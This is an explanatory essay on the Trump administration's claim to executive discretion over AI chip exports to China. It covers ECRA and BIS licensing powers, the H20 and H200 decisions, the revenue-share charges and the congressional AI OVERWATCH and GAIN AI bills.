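# The Trump administration's case for executive discretion over AI chip exports

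## Who decides on AI chip exports under current law

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. The main law behind these restrictions, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), gives the president a general power over exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence, who may buy them and on what conditions. ECRA itself does not list AI chips or set terms for selling them to China. Executive discretion here means the freedom to set, change or waive export rules without a new act of Congress. In 2025 and 2026 President Donald Trump's administration used this discretion to block some chip sales to China and later to allow them, while members of both parties in Congress tried to write limits into law.

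Whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China is a separate question from who should decide. Someone may favour the sales but want Congress to set the terms, or oppose them but prefer to leave the decision to a president, who can act in a day.

### The chips and why Washington controls them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, which carry out a huge number of calculations at once. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) explains that developers need them both for training, which means building a model by processing vast amounts of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the leading chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Chinese firms design their own chips but cannot produce as many as Chinese AI developers want, so American permission to export matters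 a good deal.

The U.S. government has tightened its controls on advanced chips since 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the stated aims are to keep the American lead in chips and AI, slow China's development of rival capabilities, and counter "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting commercial technology to military use. The law treats these chips as "dual-use" goods because a chatbot company and a weapons laboratory can use the same processor.

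Nvidia made the H20, one of the chips at the centre of the dispute, only because of these rules. In October 2022 BIS placed export controls on Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS controlled those too in 2023, and Nvidia then brought out the H20, which fell below the new thresholds. The H20 is an H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory.

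The H200 and the H20 are both Hopper-generation chips, but Nvidia did not weaken the H200 for the Chinese market. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think tank report that warned against large sales, put the H200 at almost six times the power of the H20 and almost ten times the control threshold. The threshold is based on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, as the South China Morning Post reported. No Chinese chip then on the market matched it.

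Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and its advantage depends on how it is measured. For a single Nvidia GB200, the Institute for Progress used a figure of 5,000 trillion operations a second, about two and a half times that of the H200. Blackwell chips cost more, so for a buyer with a fixed budget the institute estimated an advantage of 1.5 times for training and anywhere from near parity to five times for inference. Nvidia has advertised thirty times for inference, but the institute reckoned that this figure compared a best case for Blackwell with a worst case for Hopper. Even the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell with roughly half the performance of the top model, would have more than 12 times the power of the H20, according to the institute's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*. A decision to allow "older" or "weaker" chips can therefore permit very different levels of computing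 power.

### How the power passed from Congress to the president

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and Congress has delegated a large part of that power. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress authorised the president to control exports of military equipment. Congress added civilian goods during the Second World War and passed the first comprehensive peacetime export control law in 1949.

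Those earlier grants had expiry dates, which were meant to make presidents return to Congress for renewal. The dates did little to constrain them in practice, because when the law lapsed, presidents kept the controls running under emergency powers. Apart from one ten-month renewal, they did so from 1994 until 2018. ECRA restored the controls' statutory basis and has no expiry date. Congress therefore has no renewal vote to use as leverage if it wants some of the power back. It has to pass a new law, over the president's veto if necessary.

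ECRA opens with a statement of policy, found in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The government is to use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary". Their first purpose is to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security, though they may also serve foreign policy. Further aims include preserving American military superiority, protecting human rights and strengthening the defence industry. Under the act, technological leadership is a matter of national security and requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. The control system is also meant to be predictable, and flexible enough to meet new threats.

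None of these aims mentions China, AI or a level of chip performance. The objectives can conflict, and the act assigns them no weights, although the statement ends with the seemingly strict condition that the executive use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives". An official could cite military potential to refuse a chip sale, or approve the same sale by citing competitiveness or the passage stating that unilateral controls are less effective where foreign suppliers widely offer the same goods. The text alone does not seem to settle which decision is right.

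The powers are just as broad. The president "shall control" exports, and the Commerce Secretary does most of the work, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons who threaten national security. The secretary also requires licences, attaches conditions to them, suspends or revokes them, and creates exceptions. A closing clause covers any other necessary action "not otherwise prohibited by law". The act therefore requires exports to be controlled but lets the executive decide nearly all of what the controls contain.

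The U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing* contains a prohibition that became important for chips: "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decision interpreting this provision, and considered it debatable whether "in connection with" also covers a payment the government collects under another statute, such as a tariff.

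Courts have had few occasions to rule, partly because ECRA removes the usual way to challenge an agency's decision. With two narrow exceptions, the act exempts everything done under it from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how judges review them. BIS therefore does not have to publish a draft rule and take public comments before it acts, and an exporter who thinks a decision is arbitrary cannot sue under the APA to overturn it.

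A court might still hear some claims, such as a claim that the executive has violated ECRA itself or the Constitution. A plaintiff would need standing, meaning a legal right to sue, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that the most likely plaintiffs would want to sue. If a chipmaker successfully challenged a charge on its exports, the government might then stop granting the licence.

### What BIS can do without Congress

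The simplest way for BIS to control a new class of chip is to amend its Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and publish the change. ECRA requires the president to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress beforehand and explain the reasons, but the committees do not vote on the change.

BIS can also drop a rule without formally repealing it. In May 2025 it announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 Biden administration measure that would have set worldwide tiers and limits for AI chip exports. BIS chose not to enforce the rule, but the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that its text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations more than a year later.

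Under ECRA, BIS can also tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence, which lets the bureau restrict one firm's sales of one product without changing the rules for everyone else. It can withdraw such a requirement just as quickly. In 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

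BIS's third power is to set the standard for reviewing licence applications, which largely determines how restrictive a licence requirement is. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts. In January 2026, with no change to the chips or to ECRA, BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions.

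Finally, BIS can restrict exports to particular foreign companies and bodies by putting them on the Entity List. Exports to them then need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS made 143 additions in 2025 by Miller & Chevalier's count, and none in the first half of 2026. One weakness of the list is that it covers only the names on it. In 2020 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which was already listed, sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese state. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. ECRA did not require BIS to list Honor, and the agency's discretion includes the choice to leave a company off the list.

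Other departments also have a say in individual licences. As Fergusson and colleagues describe the process, Commerce has nine days to act on an application or refer it, and State, Defense and Energy then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If a department doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go to a committee whose chair the Commerce Secretary selects, then to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president, who faces no deadline. These steps limit Commerce's discretion but hardly constrain the White House, because they rest largely on a 1995 executive order that a president can amend.

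### How a statutory limit differs

ECRA already contains a few statutory limits, which are rules set by Congress that the executive cannot change on its own. Commerce "shall deny" an application for any activity that would make a material contribution to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. The executive must notify congressional committees at least 30 days before it licenses goods that could add significantly to the military strength of a country whose government has repeatedly supported terrorism. The licensing process must also lead to denial where an export would significantly harm the American defence industrial base. Officials still judge the facts, including what counts as "material" or "significant", but once they make a finding, the statute determines the consequence.

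Congress has gone further before. Khawam recalls that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, passed after concern about technology reaching China, reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control over them from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Congress can also write softer limits. A 2024 law on Iran extends American licensing to certain goods made abroad. It lets the Commerce Secretary waive the requirement in the national interest after reporting the reasons to Congress, and it lapses after seven years.

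BIS opened the way for H200 sales by publishing a rule. If a statute had barred those sales without allowing a waiver, the same change would have required a majority in both chambers of Congress. Bills such as the AI OVERWATCH Act would create statutory limits for the most advanced chips. The drawback is that such limits are harder to update. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, but a threshold in statute stays fixed unless Congress votes again or has provided a way to adjust it.

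### The officials

Trump holds the authority granted by ECRA and makes the final decision in any dispute over a licence. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, runs the department that contains BIS, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler heads the bureau. Lutnick came to the post from Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment firm that held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock at the time, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, call Trump "the ultimate decider" on export controls. Their unnamed sources also complained that Lutnick had stalled chip curbs Trump had approved, which suggests that running the department gives him some influence too.

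David Sacks, a technology investor, joined the administration as White House AI and crypto "czar", an advisory post to which ECRA gives no licensing power. By July 2026 he had dropped the title but kept his influence, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, and was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council as a body that advises the president and makes recommendations. Sacks cannot grant or refuse a licence, but the law leaves the executive so much discretion that an adviser who persuades the president can change export policy without having to persuade Congress.

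## The administration's decisions and the reasons it gave

### Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency objected to "burdensome new regulatory requirements" that it said would have held back American innovation, and to the harm to diplomatic relations from putting dozens of countries in a second tier. Under Secretary Kessler stopped the rule's worldwide limits before they took effect by telling enforcement officials not to apply them. BIS left the formal repeal and a replacement for later.

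Kessler said the administration would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and the possible consequences of using American chips to train or run Chinese AI models. So the administration was arguing for freer sales to friendly countries but had not yet made a case for selling to China.

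### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the administration tightened controls on China by halting sales of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip over national security concerns, according to the Associated Press report *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (Fortune, 2025). It notified the companies that they needed licences, without publishing a new rule. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

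The ban lasted about three months. On July 14 Nvidia said it would soon resume H20 sales because the administration had signalled it would grant the licences. The licence requirement stayed in place.

Lutnick defended the reversal on CNBC the next day (Quartz, 2025). He said the H20 was only America's "fourth best" chip. He argued that China could build its own chips, so the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and keep Chinese customers buying. The aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Developers who have written code for Nvidia's chips have a reason to buy more of them.

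Lutnick gave a second reason in the same interview, saying the renewed sales were part of a deal over rare earth magnets (*Lutnick outlines US trade strategy on China chips, steel tariffs*, 2025). Sacks also spoke on CNBC that day, but Lowe's summary of his remarks does not mention the magnets (*US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip", opposed selling China the latest models, and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei.

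Lutnick used two different standards. "Fourth best" compares a chip with Nvidia's other chips, so the permitted level rises whenever Nvidia releases something new, while "one step ahead" compares it with what Chinese firms can make. If Nvidia improves faster than its Chinese rivals, its fourth-best chip could end up several steps ahead of theirs.

### The 15% deal

On August 11, 2025, Trump told a White House news conference that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked for looser restrictions. Trump wanted the company to "pay us as a country something" in return, "because I'm giving you a release", according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). He had asked for 20%, and Huang bargained him down. AMD was to pay the same share. Trump said the money was for the country,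 adding, "I don't want it myself," according to Capital Brief.

Trump responded to the security concern by saying that the H20 was "obsolete" and that China already had an equivalent under another name. He was more protective of Blackwell, which he called "super-duper advanced" (The National, 2025), but he would consider selling a version with its performance cut by 30% to 50%.

The legal basis for the revenue share was unclear from the start. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, asked the administration what authority it had to demand a share of revenue in exchange for licences. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that former officials had pointed to ECRA's ban on licence fees. A BIS official said the licences themselves did not list the payment as a condition. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality of the arrangement,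 and that the administration might extend it to other companies.

Nvidia never paid the 15%. Its general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified to congressional investigators in December 2026 that the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" of receiving it. He had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", according to Gooding (2026), *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, a Newsweek report on the transcript. Teter cited both the fee ban and the Constitution. He said Nvidia had shipped few H20s under the licences and had paid no share on them. Nvidia has an obvious interest in denying an unlawful payment, but Teter was under oath, and his account fits what the BIS official had said about the licences.

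Teter also said that Trump was "casting around" for a rate, asking what would happen to Nvidia's business if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, and that Huang explained the commercial effects. On this account, Trump was trying to find out how large a fee Nvidia's business could sustain, and nothing in it links the percentage to a security risk or to the cost of processing a licence.

### Approving the H200

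On December 8, 2025, after weeks of discussion with advisers, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that 25% would go to the United States. He said he had told China's leader, Xi Jinping, who "responded positively!" Fortune (2025) reported that the approval did not cover Blackwell or Rubin, the generation due after it. AMD, Intel and other companies were to get similar terms.

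Trump's reasons were mostly economic. He said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and he attacked the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on "degraded" products "that nobody wanted" (*Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*, preserved by TrumpDailyPosts, 2025). According to The Decoder, officials presented the decision as a compromise, arguing that a total embargo might push Huawei and other Chinese companies to develop competitive chips sooner.

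This was a large change from July. The H20 was the kind of degraded product Trump was now complaining about, and Lutnick had defended its sale by saying that China would not get even America's third-best chip. The Congressional Research Service describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best. The administration still argued for keeping Chinese customers, but it had dropped its July limit on what they could buy.

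### The January 2026 rule

The post did not amend any regulation; the Bureau of Industry and Security did that five weeks later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. The agency did not take public comments first, as ECRA allows. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States that have total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's total processing performance is 15,832, well within the first limit.

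An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions to qualify:

- **Supply at home.** Exports must not delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Computing power shipped to China and Macau in a given product cannot exceed 50% of what American customers have received in the same product. The count starts when the product first went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
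- **Customers.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users in China and seven other places, or with parent companies there. A buyer that rents out computing power must keep military and blacklisted users from gaining access over the internet.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check each shipment there, though it may test a sample.

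BIS and the other departments can still refuse a licence to an exporter that meets the conditions, and BIS can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". The process also relies heavily on what exporters certify about their customers, though BIS says it will routinely check.

The volume cap protects American buyers and keeps Chinese purchases of each product below American ones. It does not limit China's total computing power, because the ceiling rises with American sales and applies to each product separately.

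Kessler argued that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". He said in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. An Nvidia spokesperson told Axios (*Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips*, 2026) that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors" on American blacklists.

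### How the 25% became an import tariff

The rule made it possible to collect the 25% charge, though it does not mention it. Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where the laboratory tests them and customs can tax them.

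Trump imposed the tax on January 14 in a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). Its legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. Lutnick had sent Trump such a finding on December 22, two weeks after Trump announced the 25% cut. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, the public sector and several other uses, so it is not clear that the tax will apply to anything except chips for re-export. *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry executives told the Financial Times the tariff was meant to implement the payments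 and shield them from legal challenge.

It is doubtful that collecting the charge through customs avoids ECRA's ban on fees. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), by the lawyer Vivian Dong, makes the fullest case against both charges. Dong argues that a percentage of licensed sales is a fee of the kind ECRA bars, wherever the government collects it, so moving collection from BIS to customs changes little beyond the form of the charge. Dong also argues that the charges are taxes, which only Congress can authorise. The Supreme Court has distinguished fees that cover the cost of a government service from charges that raise revenue, and a quarter of a chip's value is unrelated to what BIS spends on reviewing an application.

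The 25% charge on H200s also raises a question under the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids taxes and duties on goods that leave any state for export. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports because they burdened the act of exporting, but it has upheld a general income tax on a company that happened to be an exporter. The question is therefore whether the government charges the 25% because the chips are going abroad, and the exemptions for domestic use suggest that it does. Routing the chips through the United States may have weakened the administration's position. Some court decisions confine the clause to goods that leave American soil, as the H200s now do, whereas the August plan would have allowed H20s to go directly from Taiwan to China.

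According to the proclamation, Commerce found that the United States makes too few chips to meet its civilian and defence needs and depends on foreign suppliers, so the president imposed a tariff on a "very narrow category" of imports. The Congressional Research Service describes other points a defender could raise. Chips made in the United States and sold to China would avoid the duty, which gives companies a reason to manufacture at home. Courts have tended to defer to presidents under Section 232, and in 1976 the Supreme Court accepted licence fees on imports under that section. In February 2026 the court ruled that a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not authorise tariffs, but observed that Section 232 does authorise duties.

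Those precedents establish that a president can use Section 232 to tax imports, but they do not settle whether he can require a product to pass through the country on its way to China and then treat its arrival as the import problem. Trump's statement that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value" doesn't help the defence.

No court appears to have ruled on the legality of either charge. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on the day of the proclamation, but they sued to obtain records of the payment agreements, not to cancel the arrangement (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). Dong thinks many others could bring a direct challenge, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American buyers who face delays, and states whose tax revenue falls with Nvidia's profits. Dong argues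 that courts can still review an agency's action under ECRA when it breaks a clear and specific prohibition.

### The argument for leaving the power with the president

Put together, the officials' statements amount to something like this:

1. Technology and diplomacy change faster than Congress can amend a statute.
2. Selling older chips to China keeps its developers on American products and denies revenue to Huawei.
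3. The power to grant or withhold chips is a bargaining asset.
4. Therefore the executive should keep that power.

The first premise is plausible, and the administration's record gives it some support. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the administration banned the H20, allowed it again, approved the H200 and rewrote the licensing rule. Congress could hardly have legislated that quickly. But between the H20 ban in April and its reversal in July, the trade talks and the administration's view of the sale had changed while the chip had not, so that episode is better evidence about diplomacy than about technology.

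The second premise supports a sales policy, but it does not by itself show who should decide, because Congress could enact the same policy by permitting exports of older chips up to a stated level. In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) accepted the aim of prolonging Chinese dependence on American hardware, but proposed a formula for achieving it. American companies would sell only chips marginally better than the best that China could produce in commercially relevant quantities, and China's total AI computing power would stay below 10% of America's. BIS could adopt that formula as a regulation, or Congress could write it into law. Congress could also choose to enact the administration's more generous terms instead.

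Only the third premise bears on who should decide. A president can offer a licence during a negotiation and withdraw it the next day, which a legislature cannot do. But this premise is in tension with the second. If Chinese reliance on Nvidia is good for the United States, then refusing to sell also hurts the United States, which makes the threat to refuse less credible. Lutnick used both ideas in one interview, describing the H20 as something America wanted China to keep buying and as part of what China got in the magnets deal. Both can be true if China needs the chips more than the United States needs the sales. But the administration justified the April ban on national security grounds, and a president who lifts such a ban in exchange for magnets has to explain why the security concern no longer applies.

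## The dispute with Congress over statutory limits

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress's main proposal of 2025, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones without banning any chip. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law.

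Under the bill, a chipmaker such as Nvidia would still have needed a licence from BIS to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese company. It would also have had to offer the chip to American customers first and certify that none of their orders were still waiting. Without that certification, BIS could not have granted the licence, even if the president supported the sale.

The bill also exempted certain "trusted" companies from some licence requirements. Caputo and Curi report that Amazon and Microsoft welcomed changes to the text. Both companies run data centres abroad and compete with Chinese cloud firms for chips, so they had reason to like both the exemption and the priority for American buyers.

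### How the White House defeated it

Sacks began lobbying against the GAIN AI Act in September 2025, and the White House Office of Legislative Affairs joined him in November. Caputo and Curi report that officials called lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and told them to oppose it. House and Senate negotiators were then merging their two defence bills. Only the Senate's contained the act, so House leaders could block it by refusing to accept it. The final text, released on December 7, omitted it. Trump announced the H200 approval the next day.

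Nvidia mainly objected that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. Warren answered that small businesses and start-ups should not have to wait behind Chinese technology giants. Nvidia had also weakened its case in November by telling investors that cloud providers' AI chips were sold out, although that does not prove that sales to China were delaying anyone's order. But if there was no shortage, Nvidia could have signed the certificate and kept exporting, and the bill would have required little of it beyond paperwork.

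Opponents objected to the paperwork itself because they expected the extra checks to delay licences. This is a fair worry about any new condition, but licensing was slow even without the bill. An Nvidia spokesperson said in November 2026 that review and licensing for the H200 had taken more than half a year, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

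Nvidia also likened the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had dropped that May. The comparison has some merit as a complaint about regulation, since both would have put conditions on a large class of chip sales, but it does not support the case for executive discretion. The Biden administration wrote the Diffusion Rule under ECRA without a vote in Congress, and a future president could do the same. A company that fears a second Diffusion Rule therefore has some reason to want Congress to limit what BIS can do.

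The January 2026 rule on the H200 makes the administration's opposition to the GAIN AI Act look even odder. Five weeks after the bill failed, BIS made protecting American orders a condition of H200 sales to China, much as the bill would have done. The important difference is that BIS can drop its condition whenever it likes. The administration seems to have been willing to put American buyers first, at least for the H200, as long as the executive kept control of the policy.

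### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump approved exports of the H200. The bill would bar sales of Blackwell chips, and any that are comparable or better, to China and other countries of concern. The executive could still approve sales of less powerful chips that need a licence, such as the H200, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review each licence and seek to block it.

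A week before the committee vote, Sacks endorsed an attack on the bill by reposting a message from an X account called "Wall Street Mav", Reuters reported. The message claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers were orchestrating the bill to undermine Trump's authority and his America First strategy. It accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of hiring former Biden staffers to push the issue. Sacks added only the word "Correct." Anthropic declined to comment on the claims. Amodei had publicly opposed the H200 sales.

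Mast responded by arguing about the chips themselves. He praised Trump for keeping Blackwell from China, then told Sacks that if Sacks wanted to recommend H200 sales to the president, "I advise the opposite." Describing the dispute as a disagreement between two advisers understates the bill, which could block sales. The committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026. Nearly every Republican on the committee supported it, which makes it hard to explain the bill as a project of Trump's enemies. One of Reuters' sources thought the media campaign against the bill had improved its chances.

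### Whose authority is it?

The charge that Sacks endorsed could mean that export decisions belong to the president by right. That is a weak constitutional argument, because the president's power over chip exports comes from Congress, which can take back part of what it delegated.

Defenders of presidential power in foreign affairs often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, a 1936 Supreme Court decision with sweeping language about the president's role abroad. The case concerned Franklin Roosevelt's ban on arms sales to the two sides in a South American war. Congress had passed a resolution authorizing the ban, so the court did not have to decide whether a president could permit sales that Congress had forbidden. The president conducts negotiations with China, and Congress cannot do so for him. A ban on Blackwell sales would still let him negotiate, but it would remove one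 of the things he could offer.

The administration raises constitutional objections to defence bills when it thinks it has them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), issued in July 2026 on the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, objected that a 60-day wait before changes to the military's regional commands infringed the president's role as commander in chief. It also raised separation-of-powers concerns about limits on naming bases and suggested that restrictions on firing federal workers might interfere with his control of the executive branch. It did not mention chip exports, but this shows little, since Banks had secured the AI OVERWATCH Act's place in the Senate's bill and the statement dealt with the House's. Still, the objections it did make concern command of the armed forces and management of the government, where the president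 has constitutional powers of his own, and he has no comparable claim to regulate trade.

Congress already reviews arms sales much as the AI OVERWATCH Act proposes to review H200 exports. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the executive notifies Congress of large sales, usually 30 days ahead, and Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop one. Presidents have operated under this system for decades. Its weakness is that the president can veto the resolution. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by the vote of one chamber, let alone one committee. Blocking a sale over the president's objection therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which Congress has never achieved. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

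Congressional review can still change an arms sale. In 1986 Ronald Reagan removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from a package for Saudi Arabia after Congress voted against it, and his veto of the resolution then survived by a single vote in the Senate. For chips, review would let members of Congress learn of a licence while they could still object. The workload looks manageable, since by May 2026 BIS had approved H200-class chips for Chinese-linked companies under 21 licence applications, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report that PBS News described. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The committee published the figures in November. BIS says it has long been open with Congress about these licences, but telling Congress about a decision concedes less than waiting for its response.

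The bill would end the president's discretion over Blackwell exports but leave him most of his discretion over H200 exports. He would have to wait a month and disclose more about H200 exports, but he could nearly always approve them in the end.

The 1999 transfer of satellite export licensing to the State Department is a precedent for the stronger measure, a ceiling on chips. President Clinton disliked the change, but he signed it into law and carried it out. If Congress could take the licensing of an entire industry's exports away from one department, it can presumably set a ceiling on chips.

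### The case against a fixed ban

The later history of satellite controls is also the best warning against writing export limits into law. Congress acted because of evidence that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, but the law covered nearly every commercial satellite and many ordinary parts, and it applied to sales to allies as well as to China. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American components. American companies complained for years, and the Defense and State Departments eventually recommended loosening the rules. Congress did not let the president move most satellites back to Commerce's list until the defence act for fiscal year 2013, and the ban on sending them to China remained.

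A chip ban could become outdated faster. If Chinese companies learned to make a chip as good as Blackwell, refusing to sell them Blackwell would cost Nvidia revenue without keeping any capability from China. BIS could respond within days. Congress would have to pass a new law, and members might hesitate to vote for one that opponents would call arming China, even after the original reason for the ban was gone.

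Trump made a version of this argument on December 1, 2026. He said Nvidia had chips coming that would make Blackwell "obsolete fairly soon", and suggested that he would then not object to selling it to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). He had called the same chip "super-duper advanced" sixteen months earlier. His argument compares Blackwell with Nvidia's next product, a weakness it shares with Lutnick's "fourth best" defence of the H20. The ban would have outlived its purpose only if China had caught up, and a new Nvidia chip does not make that happen.

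The current version of the AI OVERWATCH Act partly meets the objection by setting the ban at no less than 18 months. If the ban lapses after that, Congress will not have repeated the mistake it made with satellites. But a fixed period doesn't track Chinese progress, so 18 months may turn out to be too long or too short, and nobody voting on the bill can know which. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed a ceiling tied to the best chip China can make in quantity. That ceiling would rise automatically as China's chips improved, but someone in the executive branch would have to decide what China can make, which would give the executive back much of its discretion.

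### The case for statute

Supporters of a statute can accept that BIS moves faster than Congress and still object that a president who can lift a security control at will can also trade it for something unrelated to security. Lutnick gave them an example when he described the resumption of H20 sales as part of a deal over rare earth magnets. The deal may have been a good one, but if the April ban had protected the country from a real danger, the deal brought that danger back, and no one outside the administration had a say in whether to accept it.

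Discretion can also weaken the president's bargaining position. If Chinese negotiators know that Trump can approve Blackwell chip sales, they have a reason to demand them in every round of talks and to withhold concessions until he agrees. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain strength by being unable to concede. A president would be in that position if he could truthfully say that Congress had forbidden the sale. But he would also lose the option of offering the chips, which matters if China would have made major concessions to get them.

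The administration has not always included chips in its negotiations with Xi. In autumn 2025 Huang asked Trump to raise chip sales with Xi. The request set off a fight inside the administration, and Caputo and Curi report that Huang's side lost. This is some evidence that the executive can restrain itself, but the restraint did little, because within weeks Trump had approved the H200 and told Xi about it personally. The issue came back when the two leaders met in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi, and Warren asked him to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

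The strongest form of statute would be a narrow one that forbids only the few sales Congress thinks too dangerous to trade for anything and leaves the president free to bargain with the rest. The AI OVERWATCH Act comes fairly close to this, since it bans Blackwell sales but lets him keep licensing the H200, subject to review.

### The defence bill of December 2026

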